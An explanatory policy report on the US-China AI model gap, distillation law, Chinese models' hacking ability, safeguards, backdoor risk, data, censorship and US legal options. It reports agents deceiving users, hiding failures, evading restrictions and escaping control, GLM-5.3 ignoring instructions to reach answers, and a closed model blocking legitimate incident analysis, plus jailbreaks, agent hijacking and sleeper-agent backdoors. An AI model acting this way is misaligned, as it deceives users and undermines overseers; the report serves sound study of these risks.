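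Copyright is unlikely to help US developers much against distillation. A federal appeals court held in 2025 that US copyright law requires a human author, and Anthropic and OpenAI assign any rights they have in a model's answers to the customer. Objecting to copying is also awkward for Anthropic, which agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

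Trade secret law comes closer to treating distillation as theft. Federal law forbids acquiring a secret by misrepresentation, which could cover the use of false identities, but it allows reverse engineering. A Chinese company could argue that it only studied the answers of a product on sale. That argument is stronger for answers that every customer sees than for reasoning that Anthropic hides. It's unclear how a court would rule. Using stolen payment cards and login details, as Anthropic alleges some of the account networks did, is a crime regardless of how the answers are used.

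Some members of Congress want penalties that do not depend on these older laws. In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee backed a bill that would require the government to identify foreign companies that extract key features of closed American models and allow it to sanction them. The government could also add companies to the Entity List, but Z.ai was already on it when, according to the agencies, it distilled American models. ASIS International's *Distillation AI Systems* reports that the White House is also exploring ways to hold foreign companies accountable, though Lawfare doubted that the White House's plan would worry Chinese laboratories. Moonshot or Alibaba could still lose American customers and suppliers if sanctioned.

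## Whether the gap is closing, holding or about to reverse

Chinese models have closed much of the gap in coding since 2024, but their lag on broader sets of tests shows no clear trend. On Epoch AI's index, every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is still months behind on broader tests, although it came first in a public ranking of website code in July 2026 and some commentators said Chinese models had caught up. A follower can improve faster than the leader by copying what works, but it needs to do more than copy to overtake the leader.

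### Who holds which view

After DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, wrote that the model was no evidence that the gap was shrinking, and that it might be widening. SemiAnalysis argued in August that open-weight models are catching up faster in each new phase of AI development. Brookings saw K3 as a sign that the gap was much smaller than people had thought. In Interconnects, Lambert put the gap at three to five months, down from the six to nine months previously under debate.

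Others went further. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, another think tank, called his report "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. David Sacks, a White House technology adviser, warned that the US was in danger of losing the race (Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026)). Sacks wants light regulation of American AI companies, and the warning supports that position. Lambert still expects American companies to make the best models, but thinks K3 should make most people see a Chinese lead as more likely.

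### Trends in the lag

CAISI's chart of US and Chinese models has a straight trend line for each country, but CAISI did not state the slopes, and readers disagree about them. The Decoder saw a widening gap. *US vs China frontier model Elo over time*, which reads approximate scores off the chart, describes two lines with similar slopes, with the Chinese line six to nine months behind.

Those readings allow a rough check. The best Chinese score rose from about 150 with DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 to 800 with V4 Pro in April 2026:

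650 points / 15 months ≈ 43 points a month

The US frontier gained about 54 points a month between GPT-5, which was at about V4's level, and GPT-5.5. If both countries kept improving at those rates, the lag would grow by two to three months a year. But this projection depends heavily on GPT-5.5. If the US series ends instead with Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 999 and came out in February, six months after GPT-5, the US gain is about 33 points a month, slower than the Chinese rate. CAISI wrote that the US frontier "tends to lead" by roughly eight months, which suggests a steady lag. Its later estimate for GLM-5.2 was six months.

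The gap seems to have widened slightly, according to Epoch AI's figures. Open-weight models trailed by three months on average between January 2023 and October 2025, and by four months between January and May 2026. The second period is short, though, and ended before K3 came out.

Jamie Dborin, the founder of the software company Doubleword, found a likely reason for the disagreement by calculating the lag of open-weight models separately on 18 measures from Artificial Analysis (Dborin, 2026, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*). The lag fell from 15 months to one or two on the coding index but rose moderately on most of the other measures, and the average stayed almost flat at just under five months. An index that gives coding a lot of weight will therefore show the gap closing, while others may show it holding.

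scaling01 found the same split between two indexes. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, Chinese developers have improved faster than American ones since about autumn 2025. Part of this could be an illusion, because scores on that index cannot exceed 100 and gains get harder near the top. scaling01 corrected for the limit and still found Moonshot and Z.ai improving faster at their peak. On Epoch's index, which has no upper limit, Z.ai gained 16.2 points a year and Moonshot 13.8, compared with 14.3 for OpenAI and 25 for Anthropic. Leaving out Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that only selected partners could use, lowers Anthropic's rate to 18.1, which is still the fastest.

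Raschka's measurements of the lag on release day look more favourable to China. The lag fell by half between R1 and K3.1 Pro, to 64 days. However, Meta's Llama 3.1 was only 71 days behind in 2024, so open-weight models as a group are about where they were two years ago.

### SemiAnalysis's three eras

Cloutier and colleagues at SemiAnalysis argue that no single set of tests can track models over several years. Developers improve their models on a popular benchmark until it no longer separates good models from better ones, and then everyone switches to another. The study therefore divides the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, from 2022 to 2024; reasoning, when models began to work through problems before answering; and agentic, when they began to carry out long tasks with tools.

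For each era, SemiAnalysis picked leading open and closed models and a set of benchmarks from the time, and combined the results into one score. The tests for the early-scaling era are mathematics word problems, short programming exercises, trivia and multiple-choice questions. The first comparison is between Meta's Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. SemiAnalysis ran most of the tests itself, with software, hardware and settings like those in use when each open model came out.

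In each new era, open models matched the era's first closed model in half the time it took in the previous era. Cloutier and colleagues explain this as a cycle in which a leading company jumps ahead with a new approach, rivals work out what it did and reproduce it, and the gap closes until another new approach opens it again. Measurements will therefore show the gap widening just after a jump and closing late in an era.

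The "clear trend" in the study consists of two halvings, since three eras allow only two comparisons. The researchers also acknowledge that choosing one leading model at a given time is subjective. They tested both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 for the current era because experts disagree about which is better.

The choice of starting point affects the measured gap even more. OpenAI released a preview of its first reasoning model, o1, on 12 September 2024 and the full version on 5 December. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days after the preview but only 46 days after the full version. A choice like this could determine whether the gap appears to have halved.

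By the time an open model matches the first model of an era, the current leader has usually released something better. The eras are also getting shorter. By scaling01's dating, the reasoning era lasted about 14 months, from the third quarter of 2024 to November 2025, while early scaling lasted about two years. If eras shorten as quickly as catch-up times, open models will be behind for the same share of each era. The first open model in the study was American, so the trend does not describe Chinese companies alone.

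### Kimi K3 and the claims of parity

The ranking that K3 topped in July comes from Arena, a company that asks people to compare models' work without knowing which model produced it. Developers preferred K3's front-end code, the code for the part of a website that visitors see, to that of every leading US model (Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026)). The ranking measures which web page people like better, so a model can do well on it without being good at mathematics, long documents or finding security flaws.

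K3 also tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's broader text ranking and came third on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. People were understandably impressed, since Sol was only a week old at the time and Fable 5 about five weeks old.

Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) contrasted these results with CAISI's estimate that DeepSeek V4 was eight months behind, and suggested that the American lead "may have collapsed". Much of that apparent collapse came from comparing different tests. CAISI measured V4 in five domains, including hacking and abstract reasoning, while Arena's front-end ranking covers only one kind of programming. Mowshowitz pointed out that K3's preliminary score on Epoch's index was exactly on the existing Chinese trend line.

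That score put K3 four to five months behind. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government testers, found K3 well below the leading US models in hacking. Even in Moonshot's own results, K3 beat Sol on only 19 of 35 benchmarks. When Moonshot released the weights in late July, K3 matched the US frontier of 23 April, the day OpenAI released GPT-5.5. Anthropic then released Fable 5.1 at the start of September, less than seven weeks after K3's launch.

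### Why following is faster than leading

A follower already knows which ideas work, so it can skip many of the leader's failed experiments. It can also study published methods and train on the leader's outputs. Lambert thinks Chinese companies need much less money in large part because they concentrate on catching up, which is cheaper than the large, uncertain steps American companies spend heavily on.

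A simple model shows why this advantage runs out. Suppose the leader improves by a points a month. The follower gains b points a month from its own research, plus a fraction k of the current gap by copying. The gap stops changing when the two improve equally fast, which happens at

gap = (a − b) / k

If a is 10, b is 4 and k is 0.2, the gap settles at 30 points, or three months of the leader's progress. A follower that starts 60 points behind gains 16 points in the first month and closes the gap by 6. It then slows down because a smaller gap leaves less to copy, so it would not reach parity in ten months, as the first month's rate would suggest. Doubling k to 0.4 would halve the final gap to 15 points. To pass the leader, the follower has to improve its own research until b is larger than a.

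Chinese companies do original research, including DeepSeek's sparse attention and Moonshot's linear attention, so b is well above zero. In July, Lambert ranked Moonshot third among developers, ahead of Meta and Google, which have far more money. Chinese companies can therefore overtake large American ones, but so far none has overtaken whichever American company was leading at the time.

### What could change the pattern

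A Chinese company is most likely to take the lead by being first with a new method. OpenAI started the reasoning era with o1, and scaling01 dates the start of the agentic era to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. If DeepSeek or Moonshot started the next era, American companies would have to catch up. They could catch up quickly if the Chinese company published its method, as DeepSeek usually has.

More chips would let Chinese companies try more ideas and train larger models, although they now have perhaps a tenth of American computing capacity. Lambert notes that these companies used to have few customers to serve, so they could use more of their chips for training. K3's popularity has left Moonshot with more customers to serve and a smaller share of its chips for training.

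A Chinese model could also top the public rankings because American companies keep their best models private. scaling01 thinks this explains much of K3's apparent success, since OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back stronger models while it was unclear how the law would treat models with dangerous abilities. Stricter safety rules could lengthen such delays. A three-month wait before each American release would shorten the public lag by up to three months, even if Chinese research hadn't improved.

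AI could instead widen the gap by speeding up the leaders' own research into better AI, a process called recursive self-improvement (RSI). Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI discussed the evidence with Lambert (2026) in September, in *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain*. Denain was most struck that OpenAI researchers' spending on the company's coding agent had been doubling every month. But some of that growth may have replaced their earlier use of ChatGPT, and Denain did not think the published evidence strongly showed that a self-sustaining acceleration was close.

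In November METR reported that OpenAI's initial training had accelerated since around March 2026. LessWrong user gw (2026) suggested in *gw's Shortform* that the jump came from OpenAI fixing a problem that had kept it from scaling up initial training for two years, then applying two years of research at once with plenty of unused computing power. If gw is right, the jump is weak evidence that AI is speeding up research. If AI is speeding up research, Chinese developers would also get some of the benefit. K3 matched Fable 5 at writing fast low-level code for AI chips, according to scaling01, and such code makes research experiments cheaper to run.

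### Forecasts that can now be checked

A week before K3's launch, SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese laboratories were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier", according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. The claim has held so far on broad indexes, although K3's first place in Arena's ranking seemed to contradict it.

The forecasts below have dates attached. All of them extend past trends, and scaling01 made its forecasts just after K3's launch.

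| Source | Forecast | Date | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dborin | Open-weight models match closed ones on the Intelligence Index | 3 December 2026 | Wrong |
| scaling01 | Moonshot reaches Mythos Preview's level on Epoch's index | 23 December 2026 (range 7 November to 22 February) | Open |
| scaling01 | Moonshot passes Anthropic on the Intelligence Index | February 2027 | Open, but Moonshot was 12 points behind in October |
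| scaling01 | Chinese models pass American ones on the Intelligence Index | Late 2027 | Open |

Dborin got his date by extending a straight line through the shrinking lag on one index. He offered it partly as a joke, then showed that the average lag across 18 measures was flat. On that date, K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on the Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis designed for comparisons over time.

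The forecast for Moonshot on Epoch's index is the next to come due. scaling01 estimates Mythos Preview's score at 161 and K3's at about 155.5, so Moonshot needs another 5.5 points to match Mythos Preview. At its past rate of 13.8 points a year, Moonshot would gain them a little under five months after K3's launch in July.

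## Security risks cited for restricting the models

Officials and researchers cite four main security risks of Chinese open-weight models. Hackers can misuse them, they may behave in ways their users don't notice, their developers' own services send data to China, and some of their answers follow Chinese censorship. The hacking risk is the best documented. It comes from the models being open, so an equally capable American open-weight model would carry it too. The data risk applies to people who use a Chinese-hosted service. The censorship and the suspicion of hidden behaviour come from the models being Chinese, although the public evidence on hidden behaviour points more to weak defences and odd side effects than to sabotage.

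### How well the models can hack

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated company networks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed models, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. On the short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

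The models did less well on long attacks. One of AISI's networks has about 20 computers, and a complete attack on it takes 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not a leading model for hacking even when it came out. AISI estimated that a run of 100 million tokens cost $1.19 with V4 Pro, $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with either version of Opus. It made these estimates before DeepSeek raised its prices in August.

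Epoch AI estimates a lag of six to seven months in hacking. Its cyber index combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits, meaning code that turns a software flaw into a working attack.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 was much weaker than the leading US models at exploiting software flaws when UK AISI and CAISI tested it together. They used ExploitBench, which covers 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of the software and the patch that fixes it, and earns credit for each stage of an attack it reaches, from crashing the program to running arbitrary code. K3 scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the leading US models. It never reached the final stage, which the US models reached on an average of 20 flaws.

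In a simulated 32-step attack on a network, K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best US models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The testers concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it access. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so real networks should be harder to attack.

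### GLM-5.3

A few weeks later, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, a much stronger hacking model. Z.ai had trained it specifically to find security flaws by having it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In Z.ai's own tests, it scored 84.5% at finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5. It was weaker at building exploits, scoring 54.4% against 78.0% for Anthropic's Mythos 5, eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reported.

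Others have since confirmed the improvement. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at writing attack code (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026). On 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far and estimated it was about four months behind the leading US systems.

Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it had kept from general release because of its hacking ability. GLM-5.3 built a working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%), a difference small enough that it could easily be due to chance. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial interest in showing that open release is dangerous, but its result fits the other evidence. In July CAISI had measured Mythos Preview at 57% on ExploitBench, close to the 54.4%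 that Z.ai reported for GLM-5.3, although the two may have used different set-ups.

The security company Irregular found a larger gap when it tested longer attacks. Its *CyScenarioBench* measures whether a model can plan and carry out an attack whose stages depend on one another, which tests of isolated tasks do not measure. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test.

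Irregular also found a reason to doubt models' scores for finding flaws. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 used code memorized from its training data in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that has memorized the original code can spot a flaw that a tester has added to it, but this would not help with code outside its training data. Closed models also use memorized code, which probably inflates their scores too.

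| Evaluator | Model and test | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, short tasks | level with Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, short tasks | level with Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, 32-step attack | level with Claude Opus 4.5 | almost 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models, hacking benchmarks | closed frontier | 6–7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.3, hacking tests | leading US systems | about 4 months |
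| Anthropic | GLM-5.3, building exploits | just below Mythos Preview | almost 5 months |

The last lag runs from the announcement of Mythos Preview in April to the release of GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August. These lags are about the same as those for general ability, so Chinese models are no longer especially far behind in hacking. AISI treats the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare by finding and fixing flaws before attackers get similar tools without the same safeguards.

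### Safeguards that users can remove

Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks while selected security partners tested it. The company also trained the model to refuse malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, according to the journalists Baptista and Chen. These systems protect only Z.ai's own service, because anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the screening and monitoring.

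The models' refusals are also weak. Anthropic's researchers reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but never worked on Claude models with their normal protections. In Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 refused none of the tasks, even without such techniques. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the British and American tests either.

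CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most requests with an openly malicious purpose but never refused to develop an exploit when the request looked like ordinary technical work. The model also answered sensitive biology questions more often than US models did.

Training the models to refuse harmful requests more reliably would reduce the risk only partly. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China estimate that anyone with a few thousand dollars of computing can remove the safeguards from GLM-5.3's weights. A developer can monitor for misuse, ban accounts and withdraw a model only while it keeps the weights private. These limits also apply to American open-weight models.

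A developer can instead try to keep dangerous skills out of the model. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The model is still far better at hacking than K3, which scored 33%. Many of the skills involved are ordinary programming skills, which Moonshot could hardly remove from a model it sells for coding.

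This kind of filtering seems to work better for biology. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text on dangerous biology from the initial training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models still lacked this knowledge after further training on 300 million tokens of such text, and the filtering did little harm to their other abilities. Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on K3's initial training, so Moonshot's filtering probably came too late to have such a lasting effect.

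### The South Korean bank breaches

The House committees present a series of breaches in South Korea as an early warning. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of the country's largest banks and other financial institutions within days. The committees cite public reports that the attacker used a Chinese open-source tool for testing network defences, and that the tool ran on a DeepSeek model.

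If those reports are right, a Chinese model was among the tools used in a serious attack, but this doesn't show that the attack depended on it. Security professionals use such tools legitimately, and a skilled attacker might have got in with a different model or with none. DeepSeek's models were not the best available for the job, since even V4 Pro did poorly on AISI's tests of long attacks. If the attacker used DeepSeek's own service, the company could have closed the account, but nobody could have cut off a private copy.

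Closed models can also be used for hacking. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were backed by the Chinese state had used Claude against about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them. Because Claude is a closed model, Anthropic could ban the hackers' accounts and warn the targets.

### Is the alarm justified?

Three days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned about open-weight models with near-frontier hacking skills, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Anthropic's researchers think GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious hackers can do.

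Security researchers warned in June that GLM-5.2 could help hackers. *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (Axios, 2026) also reported the counterargument that the AI-made exploits seen in real use are often poor. Nathan Lambert responded to similar fears about GLM-5.3 on 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai released the weights, by saying that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. He thinks this weakens the case for banning open models (Blanco, *GLM-5.3*, 2026).

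Lambert's point is good evidence against an immediate disaster but weaker evidence about the longer term, because criminals need time to build a new model into their tools. Investigators may also never learn which model an attacker ran on a private server. A clearer sign would be a rise in successful attacks by people who previously lacked the skill, and reports of the Korean case don't establish whether the attacker was one of them.

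Defenders can use the same models. Z.ai argues that small security teams and volunteer maintainers of open-source software should have strong defensive tools, instead of a few closed companies deciding who gets them. Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software, which shows how useful such a model can be to defenders with access. A bank or hospital can also run an open-weight model on its own machines to check confidential code that it would not send to an outside company.

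Whether attackers or defenders gain more depends largely on how fast people fix the flaws the models find. An attacker needs only one unfixed flaw, while a defender has to write a fix, test it and get every user to install it. Z.ai's two-week delay left little time for that. However, barring American companies from using the models would take a tool away from defenders, while foreign hackers would keep the copies they already have.

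### Hijacked agents and insecure code

CAISI tested three DeepSeek models in 2025 and found them much easier for attackers to hijack than American models. An agent that reads email, for example, may open a message in which an attacker tells it to do something other than its task. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model followed such instructions 12 times as often as agents built on US frontier models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. In simulated tests, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malware and leaked passwords. When testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, the same model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models.

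These results are old and do not describe Chinese models in general. In July 2026, none of the publicly available hijacking attacks that CAISI tried worked on GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system to search for new attacks, and GLM-5.2 resisted these longer than the other open-weight models in the test but not as long as the closed US models. Resistance to hijacking therefore seems to depend on how much work a developer puts into security, and Z.ai has shown that a Chinese developer can do much better than DeepSeek did.

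CrowdStrike, an American security company, has published the strongest evidence that political content in a prompt can affect a model's technical work. In November 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's R1 wrote code with serious security flaws 19% of the time on ordinary tasks. The rate rose to 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded weights itself, so a filter on DeepSeek's servers could not have caused these results.

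CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code. It favored the explanation that a model that learns to treat certain topics as bad may, as a side effect, behave badly in other ways when those topics come up. The effect on most companies is small because their programmers rarely mention topics such as Tibet. The 19% rate of insecure code in ordinary tasks is a bigger concern for them, and they can deal with both problems by checking the code before they use it.

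Agents based on Chinese models also misbehave in less political ways. When Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory, the model repeatedly did so anyway to reach the right answer. Reuters found at least 20 studies and evaluations in which agents based on Chinese models deceived users, hid failures or tried to get round restrictions, AsiaOne reported. Reuters found no evidence that any of these agents had escaped their operators' control, though some agents at US companies had. Such problems come from how developers in both countries train models.

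### Can anyone detect planted behaviour?

A developer could also train a model to behave normally until it sees a trigger. In January 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained such a model as an experiment. It wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. When the researchers searched for prompts that triggered the behaviour and trained the model not to misbehave on them, the model got better at recognising its real trigger and hid the behaviour more effectively.

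Ordinary testing is unlikely to find a backdoor's trigger, because there are too many possible prompts to try. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a developer can plant a backdoor that no practical test of a model's inputs and outputs will reveal.

Examining the model's internal activity is more promising. A few months after the 2024 experiment, Anthropic researchers found that a simple classifier using this activity could predict almost perfectly when the model was about to insert flaws. The method requires access to the weights, so outsiders can try it on Kimi or DeepSeek but not on a closed model. However, the researchers had planted the behaviour themselves and knew what they were looking for. A state might make its backdoor much harder to detect.

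A company that retrains a model cannot be sure that this removes planted behaviour. Cursor updated all of Kimi K2.5's parameters to make Composer 2, but a 2024 experiment showed that planted behaviour can survive further training that does not target it.

The House committees warn that Chinese models' behaviour can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect. The experiments support the claim that this is possible, but they are not evidence that a Chinese developer has planted such behaviour. Outsiders might also be able to plant behaviour in an American model. In 2025 Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 doctored documents in the training data were enough to make models of up to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase.

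Chinese models differ from others in that the Chinese state could order their developers to plant hidden behaviour that a trigger would activate. Chinese law requires companies to help the state's intelligence services, and a coding model used inside many American companies would be an attractive target. An attempt would be risky for the developer, because others can inspect published weights for years, and the developer could lose most of its foreign customers if anyone found the planted behaviour even once. The risk is therefore probably small for ordinary business software, but it is harder to accept in a power grid or a weapons system, where one successful trigger could do enormous damage.

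### Data sent to servers in China

The risk to users' data applies only to people who use a Chinese company's own app or API, and DeepSeek has mishandled some of this data. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open, with more than a million log entries that included users' chats and secret access keys. DeepSeek closed it soon after Wiz reported it. In April 2025 South Korea's data protection regulator found that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts without their consent to Volcano Engine, a cloud company affiliated with TikTok's owner ByteDance. DeepSeek told the regulator that it had stopped.

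American companies also leak data and share it with suppliers, but the particular concern about China is that foreign users have little chance to learn of a government demand for their data or object to it. This matters more for coding agents than for casual chats, since an agent may send large parts of a company's private code to the server. A rule aimed at this risk would have to cover the services. Applying it to the weights would also restrict companies that never send data to China.

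### Censorship and slanted answers

Chinese rules from 2023 require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so developers train their models to avoid or reshape answers on topics such as Taiwan and the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. In a 2026 *PNAS Nexus* study, Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked several models 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek refused 36% of them and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama refused less than 3%.

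In CAISI's 2025 tests, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the US models did. The tests covered only one government's narratives, so they don't show whether American models have a slant of their own. NIST published the findings alongside a statement from Commerce Secretary Lutnick that American AI "dominates", which made it easier for critics to dismiss the findings as political, but Pan and Xu's results suggest that the difference is real.

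Some of the censorship happens in the hosted service and some is built into the weights. DeepSeek's app can begin an answer on a forbidden topic and then delete it, because a separate filter checks the text as it appears. A company that runs the weights itself avoids that filter, but the model keeps any censorship it learned in training. This hardly matters for fixing bugs, but it matters much more if a school uses the model to teach history or a news site uses it to summarise articles about China.

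Open weights also let other people retrain the model. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released a version of R1 that it had trained on about 40,000 prompts covering some 300 censored topics. Perplexity said the new version answered questions on these topics and reasoned as well as the original. Refusals are easy to notice and correct by retraining, but an omitted fact is harder to catch because the person checking the answer has to know what is missing.

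## Legal routes to keeping Chinese models out of the US market

The US government could restrict Chinese models through a trade blacklist, supply-chain rules, emergency economic powers or a new law, but by early December 2026 it had not banned private companies from using them. These tools work best against products that depend on their supplier for parts, updates or a running service, but a company that has downloaded a model's weights needs none of those. A ban would therefore mostly affect large businesses and American companies that host the models, while doing little to stop people from running small private copies and nothing to stop hackers abroad from using the models.

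| Route | Who decides | What triggers it | What it forbids | Weights already downloaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | A committee of several government departments | Signs that a company acts against US security or foreign policy | Unlicensed exports to the company | Legal to keep and run |
| ICTS rules | The commerce secretary | Undue risk from technology tied to a foreign adversary | Whatever dealings the secretary names, which can include use | Depends on the order |
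| Emergency economic powers | The president | A declared emergency over a foreign threat | Dealings in property in which foreigners have an interest | Possibly exempt, but no court has decided |
| Act of Congress | Congress and the president | Enough votes | Whatever the act covers, within the Constitution | Depends on the act |

### The Entity List

The Entity List restricts exports to the companies on it. Officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, can add a company by majority vote if specific facts suggest that it threatens US national security or foreign policy. Anyone who then wants to send the company goods, software or technology covered by US export rules needs a licence. Americans can still pay the company and download its files, because neither is an export of controlled technology.

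Putting a Chinese laboratory on the US Entity List does not stop Americans from using its models, though press accounts often miss this. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), for example, says that listing Chinese laboratories would "effectively block American access to their technology". Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025, and Americans still use its models. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with an American closed model, but the model's safeguards treated the requests as hacking and blocked them. Hugging Face then used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own machines, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*.

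A listing could still deter companies from using a model. An American host that works with Moonshot to run Kimi efficiently might want to send Moonshot unpublished code, and sending such code to most listed companies requires a licence even if the code is ordinary. Kimi K3's licence requires larger hosts to sign an agreement with Moonshot, so if Moonshot were listed, they would have to deal with it while making sure it received nothing controlled. Banks, investors and government customers might also treat the listing as a warning. A business that downloads a DeepSeek model under the MIT licence and never contacts DeepSeek would have much less to worry about.

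### Published weights under the export rules

US export rules generally exclude published software and technology, such as material posted on a website open to everyone. Weights on Hugging Face appear to qualify, so an American host normally needs no export licence to pass them on. BIS could narrow the exclusion, which is in its own regulations, but it would still be controlling transfers to foreigners, not an American company's use of a foreign file at home. Just Security called the idea of applying export controls to imports "puzzling".

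Export law has far more power over closed models than over open-weight ones. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models worldwide, as Khawam recounts. A similar directive to Moonshot could not take Kimi K3 off the market, because copies would keep running even if the company complied.

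### Supply-chain rules and emergency powers

The ICTS rules, which grew out of a 2019 executive order, come closer to an import ban. They let the commerce secretary block or set conditions on dealings in information technology from companies under the control or jurisdiction of a foreign adversary, such as China. To do so, the secretary must find that the dealings pose an undue or unacceptable risk. Dealings can include importing, installing and using a product, so on paper the rules could cover weights that a company already has.

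The commerce secretary can either investigate one company's products or write a rule for a whole class of technology. The Commerce Department took the first approach in June 2024, when it barred Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, from making new sales in the United States and, from late September, from sending updates. People who kept using the software faced no penalty. The same order against Moonshot would do much less, because antivirus software quickly becomes less useful without updates, while a downloaded language model keeps working as well as before.

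The department took the second approach with connected cars. Its January 2025 rule bans certain Chinese and Russian software starting with model year 2027 and communications hardware starting with model year 2030. The rule took about ten months to go from first public notice to final version. Moonshot replaced Kimi K3 with K3.1 Pro in three months, so a similar rule for AI would have to name developers or a type of technology instead of particular models. The car rule also exempts most open-source software whose complete human-readable code is public. Model weights probably wouldn't qualify because they aren't human-readable.

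The ICTS rules rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets the president declare an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad, then restrict dealings in property in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest. The Treasury usually enforces such orders through sanctions. Full sanctions on Moonshot would bar Americans from paying for its API or signing a hosting agreement with it.

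A free download is harder to stop. In 1988 Congress removed the president's power under the act to restrict imports of "information or informational materials", and in 1994 it extended this exemption to every format. Its examples include publications, films and news feeds. The exemption helped defeat President Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok in 2020, when federal judges in Washington and Pennsylvania found that the restrictions probably violated it. President Biden withdrew Trump's orders in 2021, before an appeals court had ruled on the question. The exemption also limits the ICTS rules, which depend on the same emergency powers.

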